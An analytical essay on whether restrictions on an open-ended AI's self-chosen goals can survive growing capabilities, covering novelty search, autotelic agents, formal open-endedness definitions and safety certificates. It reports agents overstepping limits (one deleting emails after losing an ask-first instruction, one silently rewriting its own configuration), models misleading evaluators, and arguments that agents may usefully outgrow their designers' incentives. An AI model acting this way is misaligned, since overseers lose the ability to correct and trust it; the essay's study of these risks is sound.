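# Whether restrictions on an AI system's goals can survive open-ended growth in its abilities

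## Open-ended search, self-chosen goals and what it means to restrict them

Open-ended AI is the study of artificial systems that keep producing new and increasingly varied results without a fixed final objective. The field began in artificial life, where researchers tried to write programs that kept inventing new forms, as biological evolution does. It now also includes agents that run on language models and write their own tasks. With most AI systems, an engineer states an objective, such as a score in a game or on a test, and trains the system to meet it. If the system does something unwelcome, the engineer can change the objective. A system that picks its own goals has no single objective to change, so anyone who wants to keep it away from certain activities has to limit the goals it can pick. Researchers disagree about whether such limits can hold as the system's abilities grow.

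### Searching without a target

Directed search optimizes for a stated objective, while open-ended search drops the objective. Novelty search is a good small example of open-ended search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it against directed search in a simulated maze, where a small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of these networks, scored each one on a run through the maze, bred new networks from the high scorers with random changes, and repeated this for up to 250,000 runs.

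In the directed version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the exit when its time ran out. This worked badly because the maze had dead ends that led towards the exit, while the real route first led away from it. The algorithm therefore evolved robots that drove into a dead end and stayed there.

Novelty search changed only the score. A robot now earned credit for ending its run somewhere new, and the exit counted for nothing. For a robot that stopped at position x, the score was

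ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest stopping place of another robot, either in the current population or in an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their day, and k is how many neighbours enter the average. A robot in a crowded corner scored low. Once robots had filled the easy places, the only way to score well was to get past an obstacle that had stopped the others. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Directed search managed 3 of 40. Choosing parents at random managed 4, so closeness to the exit was worth nothing as a guide.

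Novelty search still depended on its designers, who defined "new" as a new stopping place and put walls around the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs (directed search in 2), because a robot could keep finding new stopping places forever in the empty space outside. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, also note that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. They had a person pick out promising robots between short bursts of novelty search, which solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. Other designs use a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before the search may build on it. So a boundary can help an open-ended search, at least where the space outside it is large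 and uninteresting.

### Agents that set their own goals

The robots in the maze had no goals of their own; the algorithm sorted them from outside. An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal, such as the sentence "grow any blue object", and R is a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved it.

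Such an agent works in a loop. It draws a goal from its goal space, the set of all goals it can represent and choose. It attempts the goal using a policy that takes both the situation and the goal as inputs. Then it judges its success with R and uses the result as a reward to adjust the policy. After many rounds it has a repertoire of skills that nobody specified one by one.

Most goal spaces are too large to practise in full, so how an agent chooses its next goal matters a good deal. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to estimate its chance of success at each goal, both now and at an earlier time. The agent then practised most the goals whose two estimates differed most. The estimates don't change for goals that it has mastered or that are impossible, so practice shifts towards the goals the agent is currently learning (or forgetting).

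Autotelic agents differ in how much they choose. The simplest ones only pick from goals whose representations and success tests the designers wrote. More advanced ones also learn the representations and tests, so the designers can't know in advance every goal these agents might choose.

A language model can choose any goal it can write down. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model some file tools, a long-term memory file and an instruction to propose its own task whenever the user gave none. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. It often repeated itself, partly because it failed to record what it had done.

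Stronger models do more with the same freedom. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no task. The agents built towers, laid out constellations and set up bowling pins. One decided to circle a monument by hopping from block to block without touching the ground. The agents started from identical conditions but developed different histories. Their self-chosen activity also made them more capable, and afterwards they generally beat inexperienced agents on four measured goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time.

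### A definition of open-endedness

For a long time, researchers used "open-ended" loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that much of the discussion now uses. A system is open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a policy, a program, a design or a discovery.

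Suppose that an observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, meaning how wrong the prediction turns out to be, and E for the average over chance. Novelty is the condition

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze what the observer knows at time t and pick any later artifact. There is always a still later one that the observer would, on average, predict worse. Learnability is the condition

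∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any later artifact better, on average, than one who has seen less. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would be surprised by Maxwell's equations and more surprised by quantum mechanics, but each paper helps the student predict the next.

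A television that shows random static fails the test. The observer first learns that the picture is uniform noise. After that, no later frame is harder to predict, on average, than any other, so there is no more novelty. If someone switches the set at intervals to a channel with some arbitrary new pattern of noise, each switch can bring novelty, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails.

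Whether artifacts are novel and learnable depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be novel but not learnable to a mouse, and both novel and learnable to an engineering student. An alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them. The learnability condition is also strict, since a single extra artifact that taught the observer nothing would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which a longer history of artifacts may fail to help the observer, as long as the probability of this stays below some small δ.

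The definition concerns a system's output, not how the system searches, so a system can be open-ended in the formal sense and still have an objective. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, trained towards the fixed objective of winning, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and taught them something.

The definition has critics. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could turn out novel and learnable policies for ever without getting better at anything. They propose to count useful information instead. For each level of expected reward ρ, their "bit-equivalent" is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions worth ρ on average:

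B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all choices of action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and I for mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reflects those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. A fixed set of n slot machines is not open-ended, however long the agent plays, because identifying any one machine takes at most log n units of information. The proofs cover only simple repeated-choice problems like this one, and they assume a reward, which many open-ended systems lack. But the objection applies directly to restrictions, because a restricted system might keep producing novelties while its abilities stayed the same.

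### What a restriction is

A goal-space restriction is a rule, filter or design choice that prevents an agent from choosing some goals. If G is the goal space, the restriction permits a subset of G and excludes the rest. The restriction is fixed if its designers set it once and do not revise it.

The world in which Gaven and colleagues trained their agent is small enough to work this through. It contains 25 elements: six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores, and water. A goal consists of a verb ("grasp" or "grow"), the element to which the verb applies, and four elements that make up the scene. That gives two verbs and five slots with 25 options each, or

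2 × 25⁵ = 19,531,250 goals

About 92 per cent of them are impossible, because the instruction asks for a rabbit and the scene has no rabbit, or because nobody can grow a desk. Now ban every goal that mentions one chosen element. The slots have 24 options left, and the permitted subset has

2 × 24⁵ = 15,925,248 goals

The ban removes 3,606,002 goals, about 18 per cent of the space, whichever element the designers choose. That number is a poor measure of how much the ban limits what the agent can learn, which varies greatly with the element. Without beds, the agent can still grow all eighteen plants and animals, but without water it can grow none of them, because a plant needs water, a herbivore needs a grown plant and a carnivore needs a grown herbivore.

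Suppose the designers choose a narrower ban and forbid only the instruction "grow cow", in any scene, which removes 390,625 goals. The agent may still adopt the goal "grow lion". In a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, it can do this only by watering the seed, feeding the plant to the cow and feeding the grown cow to the lion. It will grow a cow even though that was never its goal. Designers who want to stop the agent from growing cows therefore need to restrict its steps as well as its goals.

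Another problem arises when the goal space grows. Suppose the designers have banned water and later add a twenty-sixth element, a lamp. If they wrote the ban as a list of forbidden goals, it doesn't cover the 625,500 new goals that combine water with the lamp, so the agent can pursue them. A list of permitted goals would instead prevent the agent from ever doing anything with a lamp. A general rule, "no water", avoids both errors but requires a way to recognise water whenever it appears, which here means checking five slots.

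Goals written in free language have no fixed slots to inspect. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can be strung together in 10⁸⁰ ways, though nearly all of them are nonsense. The bigger problem is that matching words is an unreliable way to identify what a goal involves. A check that bans the letters "water" misses "irrigate the seedlings" and blocks "paint a watercolour". To apply the ban properly, a person or a model has to judge what a sentence means, what achieving it would involve, and whether that falls under the ban. Letting an agent write its own goals gives it an enormous space of things to learn, but designers can no longer restrict them by listing which goals are allowed.

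### Where a restriction can sit

Designers can build a limit into the goal representation. If they delete water from the list of elements, the agent cannot form a goal that involves water, so its choices need no later check. This kind of restriction is about as firm as any can be while the representation stays closed. But an agent that learns new representations, or has a whole language to work with, may find another way to express what the designers left out.

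Designers can also put a filter outside the learner. The agent can then propose any goal it can express, and separate software blocks some of those goals or the actions that would carry them out. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran without any task, while the program around the model prevented every external action except observation and communication. Cloos and colleagues likewise gave their agents six commands for moving and handling objects, and cut them off from the internet and the simulator's source code. Such an agent can form the goal of looking something up online but cannot act on it. The filter depends on how well its designers understand what the permitted actions make possible, and they may not understand this fully. Some of Cloos and colleagues' agents discovered a technique that the simulator's builders had not known was possible.

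The last remaining place for a restriction is the learner's own trained values. The agent could express an excluded goal and nothing outside it would prevent this, but training has left it disinclined to choose that goal. Such leanings can arise without anyone planning them. Nachkov and colleagues trace their agent's steady output of small utilities to the tasks common in a language model's training data. A restriction of this kind moves with the agent and needs no separate enforcement, but it is the hardest to inspect, and further training may alter it.

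Written instructions sit outside the model's weights, but they work only because training has made the model likely to follow them. The island agents began with a file that described them as curious and easily bored. To test how much the behaviour depended on this file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a shorter system prompt. Nachkov and colleagues say that no agent is absolutely open-ended, because its implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it sets. That is true of every system described so far, but the constraint may not be one that anybody would have chosen.

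### What survival requires

To survive growth in a system's abilities, a restriction must stay in force, keep excluding what its designers meant it to exclude, and leave room for the abilities to grow.

A restriction stays in force if the rule, filter or trained leaning behind it still operates. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes two reported failures that required no attacker. Both involved agents that ran on OpenClaw, software for autonomous assistants. One agent had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the routine that condensed the memory discarded the instruction, and the agent began to delete messages. The other agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

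A restriction can stop excluding the right things even while it operates exactly as written. Sheth and colleagues point out that an open-ended agent and its environment both change over time, so constraints that suited an early stage may become ineffective later. The list of forbidden goals that lacked the lamp is a toy example, since the world had changed while the list still worked as written.

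The need to leave room for growth makes the problem hard, because an agent with no permitted goals would meet the other two conditions forever. The restriction has to leave enough permitted goals for the agent to keep gaining abilities, and if Zhu and Van Roy are right, that requires more than a supply of novelties. Nobody has a general method for this. Hughes and colleagues want people to guide open-ended systems towards useful and safe discoveries, but they call it an open problem to direct such a system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended.

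## The argument that open-ended systems outgrow fixed restrictions

The case for doubting that a fixed restriction can hold comes largely from people who build open-ended systems and want them to work. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether designers can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. One reason for doubt is that each product becomes material for later ones, and accidents early in a run shape everything after them. The end products are so far removed from the starting conditions that a designer may be unable to work out what a small change at the start would do. Ecoffet and colleagues also allow that such searches may instead drift towards regular patterns that designers could learn to predict and use.

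### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including safety, even if nobody writes that down. Explicit incentives are what the search algorithm actually rewards. When the search produces agents that can themselves learn, agent incentives are what those agents pursue in practice.

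In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants a program to label pictures correctly rewards it for correct labels. The translation can still go wrong, as when a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt learns to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. But in directed search, the designer can find the mistake in the reward and correct it.

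In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something worthwhile. Novelty search rewarded the maze robots for stopping somewhere new, although the experimenters wanted a robot that reached the exit. Someone hoping to produce general intelligence might reward simulated organisms for surviving and reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an economic regulator, or to an organisation that allocates research funds. If the search produces something dangerous, the explicit incentives will not have specified it, so there may be no obvious part of them to change.

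The argument's main example is biological evolution, treated as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seems to have nothing to do with intelligence, yet humans appeared. Humans don't pursue survival and reproduction as such. They feel hunger, which kept their ancestors fed, and sexual desire, which led their ancestors to have children. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, and contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

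The example of evolution applies most directly to restrictions that are part of an agent's trained values. Suppose that a search penalises every agent that a detector catches damaging its surroundings. The surviving agents might be reluctant to do damage anywhere, or only where the detector works. Both kinds earn the same score until they reach a place that the detector doesn't cover, and an agent with growing abilities will reach more of those places. The example is much less relevant to a filter outside the agent, because the filter doesn't depend on the agent's learned values.

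### Whether agents should outgrow their incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues think the gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives may have benefits as well as drawbacks. Human reason first served survival, but people later used it to question their desires and build institutions with other aims. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would discard love, justice and creativity as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans moved beyond the incentives of the process that made them. It may therefore be desirable for agents produced by an open-ended search to do the same. If so, the approach conflicts with much AI safety research, where the goal is to tie an AI's incentives closely to human ones.

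Proponents of this argument worry about agents like the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent agent that, in a well-known thought experiment, turns the planet's resources into paperclips because that is its objective. The agent may understand that the objective is trivial and pursue it anyway. An agent that could question its objective might stop.

But humans are only one case, and they are judging themselves. People who value love and justice will naturally approve of the process that produced those values. Any agent that had left its original incentives behind would also approve of its new aims, whatever they were, so its approval doesn't show whether anyone else should welcome the change. With an open-ended AI, people would be the ones whose purposes the agent was leaving behind.

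The human example is also mixed, because obesity and addiction come from the same gap that made room for justice. The paperclip story rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's abilities and goals can vary independently. Ecoffet and colleagues say that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. If it is true, an agent that drops one objective could move to almost any other. Evolution also had no foresight and could not intervene when contraception appeared, whereas designers can stop a run. The human case is good evidence that a capable agent can outgrow an incentive that nobody enforces, but weaker evidence that it can outgrow a restriction that somebody does enforce.

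### Foxes, toads and bees

Ecoffet and colleagues found evidence in breeding and ecology both for and against the idea that people can control the products of an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, and humans turned wolves into dogs, so deliberate shaping can work well even on creatures that nobody designed. But an attempt to increase honey production resulted in "killer bees". People also brought cane toads to Australia to deal with a particular problem, but the toads had no effect on it and did great ecological damage.

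The fox experiment is the better of the two encouraging examples, because the dog may owe less to deliberate breeding than Ecoffet and colleagues suppose. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the common view that domestication is a human achievement and argue that domestic species arose from a wider variety of interactions.

The fox breeders also decided which animals reproduced, a control that nobody had over the toads. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels base an argument about AI on this difference. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, summarise it as a distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. They find the distinction useful but hard to apply until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

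Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI could escape even from a breeder setting, in which humans control its reproduction. Animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals' reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system better at deceiving them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

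This argument gives a stronger reason to expect a restriction to fail than anything in Ecoffet and colleagues, because it predicts steady pressure against the restriction as well as occasional accidents. But the pressure exists only if escaping the restriction leaves a system with more copies or more reward. Maarten Boudry, a critic of the argument, denies that this holds for today's language models. He points out in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model's future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is a fair point about deployment but less convincing about training, where a model that fools its grader earns reward for it. Sheth and colleagues cite work in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators in this way.

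Boudry and Simon Friederich had earlier argued, in *The Selfish Machine*, that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, so AI under human direction need not acquire the drives of wild animals. Their argument is less reassuring about open-ended search, which works by giving up some of that direction. But a designer who still decides which agents to copy keeps at least part of the control that a fox breeder has.

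Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and say that the existing evidence doesn't settle whether anyone can productively resolve the tension between creativity and control. One way they suggest to find out is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random events to see how far they diverge. The island agents of Cloos and colleagues are a small example of such divergence. They developed different histories from identical conditions, though nobody has shown that the differences mattered for safety.

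Later researchers have left the question open too. *OMNI* (2023), which uses a language model to choose interesting tasks for an agent, states in an appendix that the safe use of open-ended algorithms is an open research question. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists the trade-off between open-endedness and controllability among topics for future research.

### Selective discovery

A search algorithm normally detects that a solution is dangerous by trying it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark called selective discovery, in which the algorithm must find good solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. In the full version, the algorithm receives two lists of niches (kinds of solution) and keeps the best solution it has found in each niche. It must reach a high standard in every niche on the desirable list without ever discovering a high-scoring solution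 in any niche on the undesirable list. This would be easy if the lists were unrelated, but much harder if, say, one contained kitchen knives and the other daggers, since progress on the first is also progress on the second.

The simpler version uses novelty search. The algorithm should discover as many new policies as possible without evaluating one that crashes into a wall.

Nobody appears to have published a run of either version. The nearest thing to the simpler one is an experiment by Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*. They had a simulated six-legged robot build up a varied repertoire of ways to walk while it stayed inside a circle with a radius of two metres. A learned model of the robot's movements predicted where each candidate gait would take it. The program then scored the safety of that position:

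ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (maxᵢ dist(sᵢ, Ω) − β)

Here, s is the robot's position, Ω is the danger zone, β is a safety margin, and the maximum runs over the positions the robot has visited. The score is zero at the edge of the margin and rises towards 1 at the safest place so far. The basic rule allows the robot to try a gait only if the predicted position scores above zero. The main experiment used a stricter rule, which also limited how far a gait could take the robot from the direction of greatest safety. Among the gaits that passed, the program chose the one least like those already in the repertoire. If the robot still strayed outside the safe area, it stopped experimenting and used a gait it already knew in order to return.

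Over ten runs with up to 10,000 trials each, the robot took an average of 1.0 step outside the circle. The same learning method without the safety rule took 1,039.5 steps outside, and a simpler method took 908. The experimenters had to put those robots back at the start an average of 114 and 54 times per run, respectively, but never had to move the restricted robot back. The rule did not shrink the robot's repertoire, which was slightly larger than that of the same method without the rule.

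Variety even seems to have helped with safety. Lim and colleagues tried generating candidate gaits with a specific target, such as gaits whose outcomes the model predicted with low confidence. The robot then learned a smaller repertoire and needed rescuing more often than when they generated candidates with no target. They suggest that the untargeted candidates gave the program a wider range to choose from.

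These are good results, but the task left out much of what makes the original problem hard. The program was given the location of the danger in advance. The only danger was walking into the wrong place, and a better gait doesn't change which places are dangerous. An average of one step outside is also more than the benchmark allows, because even one evaluation is too many if the behaviour being evaluated is catastrophic. *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) applied the method to a real robot, with a recovery zone around the area for new gaits. This makes the method more practical, but the danger is still just as easy to recognise.

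### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues argue more formally, from the definition of open-endedness, in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) and in a later version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The novelty condition requires that, whatever an observer knows at time t, some later artifact is always harder to predict. An evaluator who certifies the system as safe at time t is therefore vouching for artifacts that nobody can foresee, and the certificate can fail for those later artifacts. One of the paper's examples is a system that keeps making scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus.

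Write h(A) for the harm that an artifact A does, and c for the most harm that the evaluator will accept. A certificate that rests on the artifacts up to time t fails if

E[h(Aₛ)] ≤ c for all s ≤ t, but ∃T > t : E[h(A_T)] > c

The novelty condition doesn't imply this, because h does not appear in it. The condition concerns the loss ℓ, which measures how badly the observer predicts an artifact. A system that composed ever more surprising melodies would satisfy it and might never harm anyone.

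The prediction errors needn't become large either. Suppose that the observer's expected loss is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = 1 − 2^−(T − t)

The loss on the next artifact is 0.5, on the one after that 0.75, and on the tenth about 0.999. Later artifacts are always harder to predict, so the system is novel. The system is also learnable, because an observer who has seen more of the history always does better on any given artifact. But the loss never reaches 1, so an evaluator whose safety judgements were reliable for any loss below 1 would never have to withdraw a certificate.

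Sheth and colleagues also restate novelty as the claim that there will always be a later artifact to which the observer gives a lower average probability. This doesn't quite follow, even for the loss function they mention, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability). Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, and gives a later one 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The later artifact has a higher average loss (1.50 against 0.69) but also a higher average probability (0.52 against 0.5). This matters little, because they could make the same argument with losses alone.

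A better reason to expect certificates to expire doesn't depend on novelty. Suppose that each artifact has the same small, independent chance p of being harmful and slipping past the restriction. After n artifacts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that comes to 63 per cent after 10,000 artifacts and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. If the chances differ between artifacts, the restriction can have a nonzero chance of holding for ever only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite total, so the chance of failure for each artifact has to shrink quickly. A fixed filter doesn't improve, so its errors would become rarer only if the artifacts became less dangerous or easier to check, and novelty is a reason to think that they won't.

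Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to test increasingly complex systems on their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophes. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour for thousands of years, without any idea of the underlying genetics. That is true, but the comparison is much less reassuring if a single failure can be a disaster, because a breeder who misjudged a dog usually ended up with one bad dog.

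Sheth and colleagues also apply the argument to alignment, meaning the match between a system's goals and its designers' values. An open-ended system's goals can change over its lifetime, so a test that finds them acceptable may later be out of date. This conclusion does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, and its objective was to win at Go throughout. The conclusion also assumes that the agent's goals change in ways the test did not cover. That assumption is plausible for an autotelic agent that learns new ways to represent goals, but much less plausible for a system whose designers keep the objective fixed.

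The argument supports only a more modest claim, that a certificate issued at time t does not guarantee anything about later times. Sheth and colleagues take this as a reason for oversight that adapts as the system changes. They mention the opposing view, that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable and safety mechanisms are therefore futile, but their formal argument doesn't support that either.

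### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed (how fast the system produces artifacts), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well the system keeps to constraints set in advance). According to their diagram, no system can have all three, so its operators must cap one. In drug discovery, they would put safety first and accept slower or less original work, while in games and art they could take more risks for the sake of novelty.

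They assert this trade-off without proving it, and they give no measure of the three quantities that would let anyone test it. In the diagram's caption they rule out having all three at once, but in the text they say that optimising two of them *often* compromises the third, which is a much weaker claim. In the later version of the paper they call the trade-off structural, but their only support is an example with OpenClaw, the software for autonomous assistants, which can show that a conflict happens but not that it has to.

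The sensible idea behind the triangle is that checking takes time, and unfamiliar things take longer to check. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for reviews. If a familiar artifact takes one hour to check and a very unfamiliar one takes five, the team can check 100 of the first kind or 20 of the second. A system that produces 100 very unfamiliar artifacts a week will have to slow down, become less original or leave most of its work unchecked, unless the team hires more reviewers or builds a faster checker. This is a limit on resources at a given moment, and whether it gets worse depends on whether checking improves as quickly as the system does.

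The walking robot is a small counterexample to the strong claim. With the same limit on trials, it was far safer than its unrestricted counterpart and slightly more varied. This was possible because checking safety took few resources. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that a system with some hard rules can still explore the rest of its space and remain open-ended, which is difficult to reconcile with a strict impossibility.

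### Harder, or different in kind

Rohin Shah, who summarised Ecoffet and colleagues' paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, was glad to see it but doubted that open-ended search needs its own safety research programme. He expected the work to look very similar to that needed for powerful AI built through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. He saw differences in how hard the problems are, but no new problems. One commenter was inclined to agree, and asked whether any distinctive features stood out.

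Ecoffet and colleagues' framework supports Shah's view, since they adapted its three levels from earlier work on AI safety in general. The vacuum cleaner and the human with a sweet tooth are familiar examples of a system that pursues something slightly different from what its designer or training rewarded. Sheth and colleagues disagree with Shah. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* states in its abstract that the challenges of such agents differ qualitatively from those of static or task-bounded models.

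The lack of a clear objective distinguishes open-ended systems from one another as much as from other systems, since many of them lack one but AlphaGo had one and still counts as open-ended. Sheth and colleagues point out that a reward function helps people predict what an ordinary learning agent will do, because behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely. Many open-ended systems can't be predicted this way, and Hughes and colleagues add that these systems become less predictable by design.

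Another candidate is that no amount of testing at time t will prepare an evaluator for everything that comes later. This differs from a model that never changes, which people can keep testing for as long as they like. The difference shrinks if the evaluator keeps watching, because learnability means that someone who has seen more of the history will predict any given later artifact better. The remaining difficulty is keeping up with the system, and Shah's description fits that well enough.

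Shah's view seems the more likely of the two, but it is less reassuring than it may sound, because a restriction can fail if a familiar problem becomes too hard. The calculation with a constant chance of failure gives the same result for an ordinary chatbot that answers millions of questions.

### The hope that good values appear unaided

Agents might still behave well if restrictions fail. Ecoffet and colleagues take this possibility seriously, so they want research on how human morality evolved and on whether agents from an open-ended search would come to respect the moral worth of humans. They note that the answer may depend partly on moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If moral realism is correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. But an agent could recognise a moral truth without acting on it, as the paperclip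 maximiser would if it agreed that its project was worthless and kept making paperclips.

A more practical argument starts from what people select AI for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the desire for domination to natural selection, under which organisms had to compete for resources. It argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which should make them more likely to flatter and obey users than to want to control or eliminate anyone. This is reasonable about commercial assistants, although a system that will please anybody will also serve people with bad aims. The argument applies less well to open-ended search, where systems may be selected explicitly for novelty or survival and have no user to please. In Tierra, an early artificial-life system in which the only goals were to survive and replicate, self-copying programs evolved into parasites, and then into parasites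 of those parasites.

Cooperation might also emerge because agents that share an environment and meet repeatedly can gain from helping each other. Ecoffet and colleagues point to earlier artificial-life research on emergent morality for hints about the conditions for friendly behaviour. But such cooperation may not be reliable, because, as Sheth and colleagues argue, the incentives between agents can push a group into an equilibrium in which each has to harm others, even if none wants to. A group of well-meaning agents may therefore behave worse than any of its members would alone.

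*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that benefit from being good to people because they depend on people to restore them after shocks. Natural selection favours some alignment at first, but it can also remove this dependence. An AI lineage may invest in restoring itself, and this investment replaces alignment once it is productive enough. People also have to direct their support to the helpful AI systems, but if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours the people who leave that work to others.

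Partial success may not be enough either. In the model, selection can favour an AI population that still helps people in some ways, but too little to stop human numbers from falling as AI becomes more abundant. The prospects are better if AI cannot restore itself, because a shrinking human population then reduces the AI population too, and with it AI's harmful influence. Restrictions on deployment do not change the selection pressure, so once people lift them, selection again favours whatever behaviour gives the greatest reproductive advantage.

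## The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. If they are right, developers could still avoid the difficulty of restricting open-ended systems by building only AI that works on whatever goals people give it, but that AI would not become superhuman however much they improved it. Anyone who wants superhuman AI would also have to take on the problem of restricting an open-ended system.

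### The steps of the argument

Hughes and colleagues define a superhuman intelligence as one that can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system would have to be capable of open-ended invention, because that is how people build up knowledge and technology, both as individuals and as societies. It could not get this ability from a fixed collection of text and images, because a system that only reproduces such a collection eventually stops producing anything new. It would therefore have to create its own explanations, test them against evidence and work out which data to learn from.

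The step from "better than any human" to "open-ended" is the weak one. An AI can be better than any human at a given moment without continuing to produce new things indefinitely. For example, a machine that answered the thousand hardest questions of its day and then never produced anything new would be beyond any human's ability, but it would not be open-ended. To exclude this machine, one has to count "keep making discoveries" among the tasks that a superhuman AI must do better than humans. That is reasonable, but it puts most of the conclusion into the definition of superhuman intelligence.

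A weaker version of the claim avoids some of this trouble. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to some time horizon τ. Similarly, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth et al.) places many current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. The claim then becomes that superhuman AI must stay novel and learnable to its observers for a long time, though nobody has worked out how long.

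The conclusion also depends on whether the AI has to outperform individuals or organisations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This definition strengthens the argument because, although many intelligent people never discover anything, universities and laboratories exist to produce new knowledge, and a system that outperformed them would have to produce it too.

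### Why a fixed dataset is not enough

Hughes and colleagues say that the foundation models of 2024, large models trained on broad collections of data, were not open-ended for any observer able to model their training data. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a model produces each artifact as an independent draw from a fixed distribution P, and that an observer at time t predicts with a distribution Qₜ. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the artifact, then

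E[ℓ(t, T)] = H(P) + D(P ‖ Qₜ)

H(P) is the randomness in the source, which no observer can remove, and D measures how far the observer's model is from the truth. The time T of the later artifact doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every later artifact is equally hard to predict. Novelty requires some of them to be harder, so the model fails the test in the same way as a television showing static.

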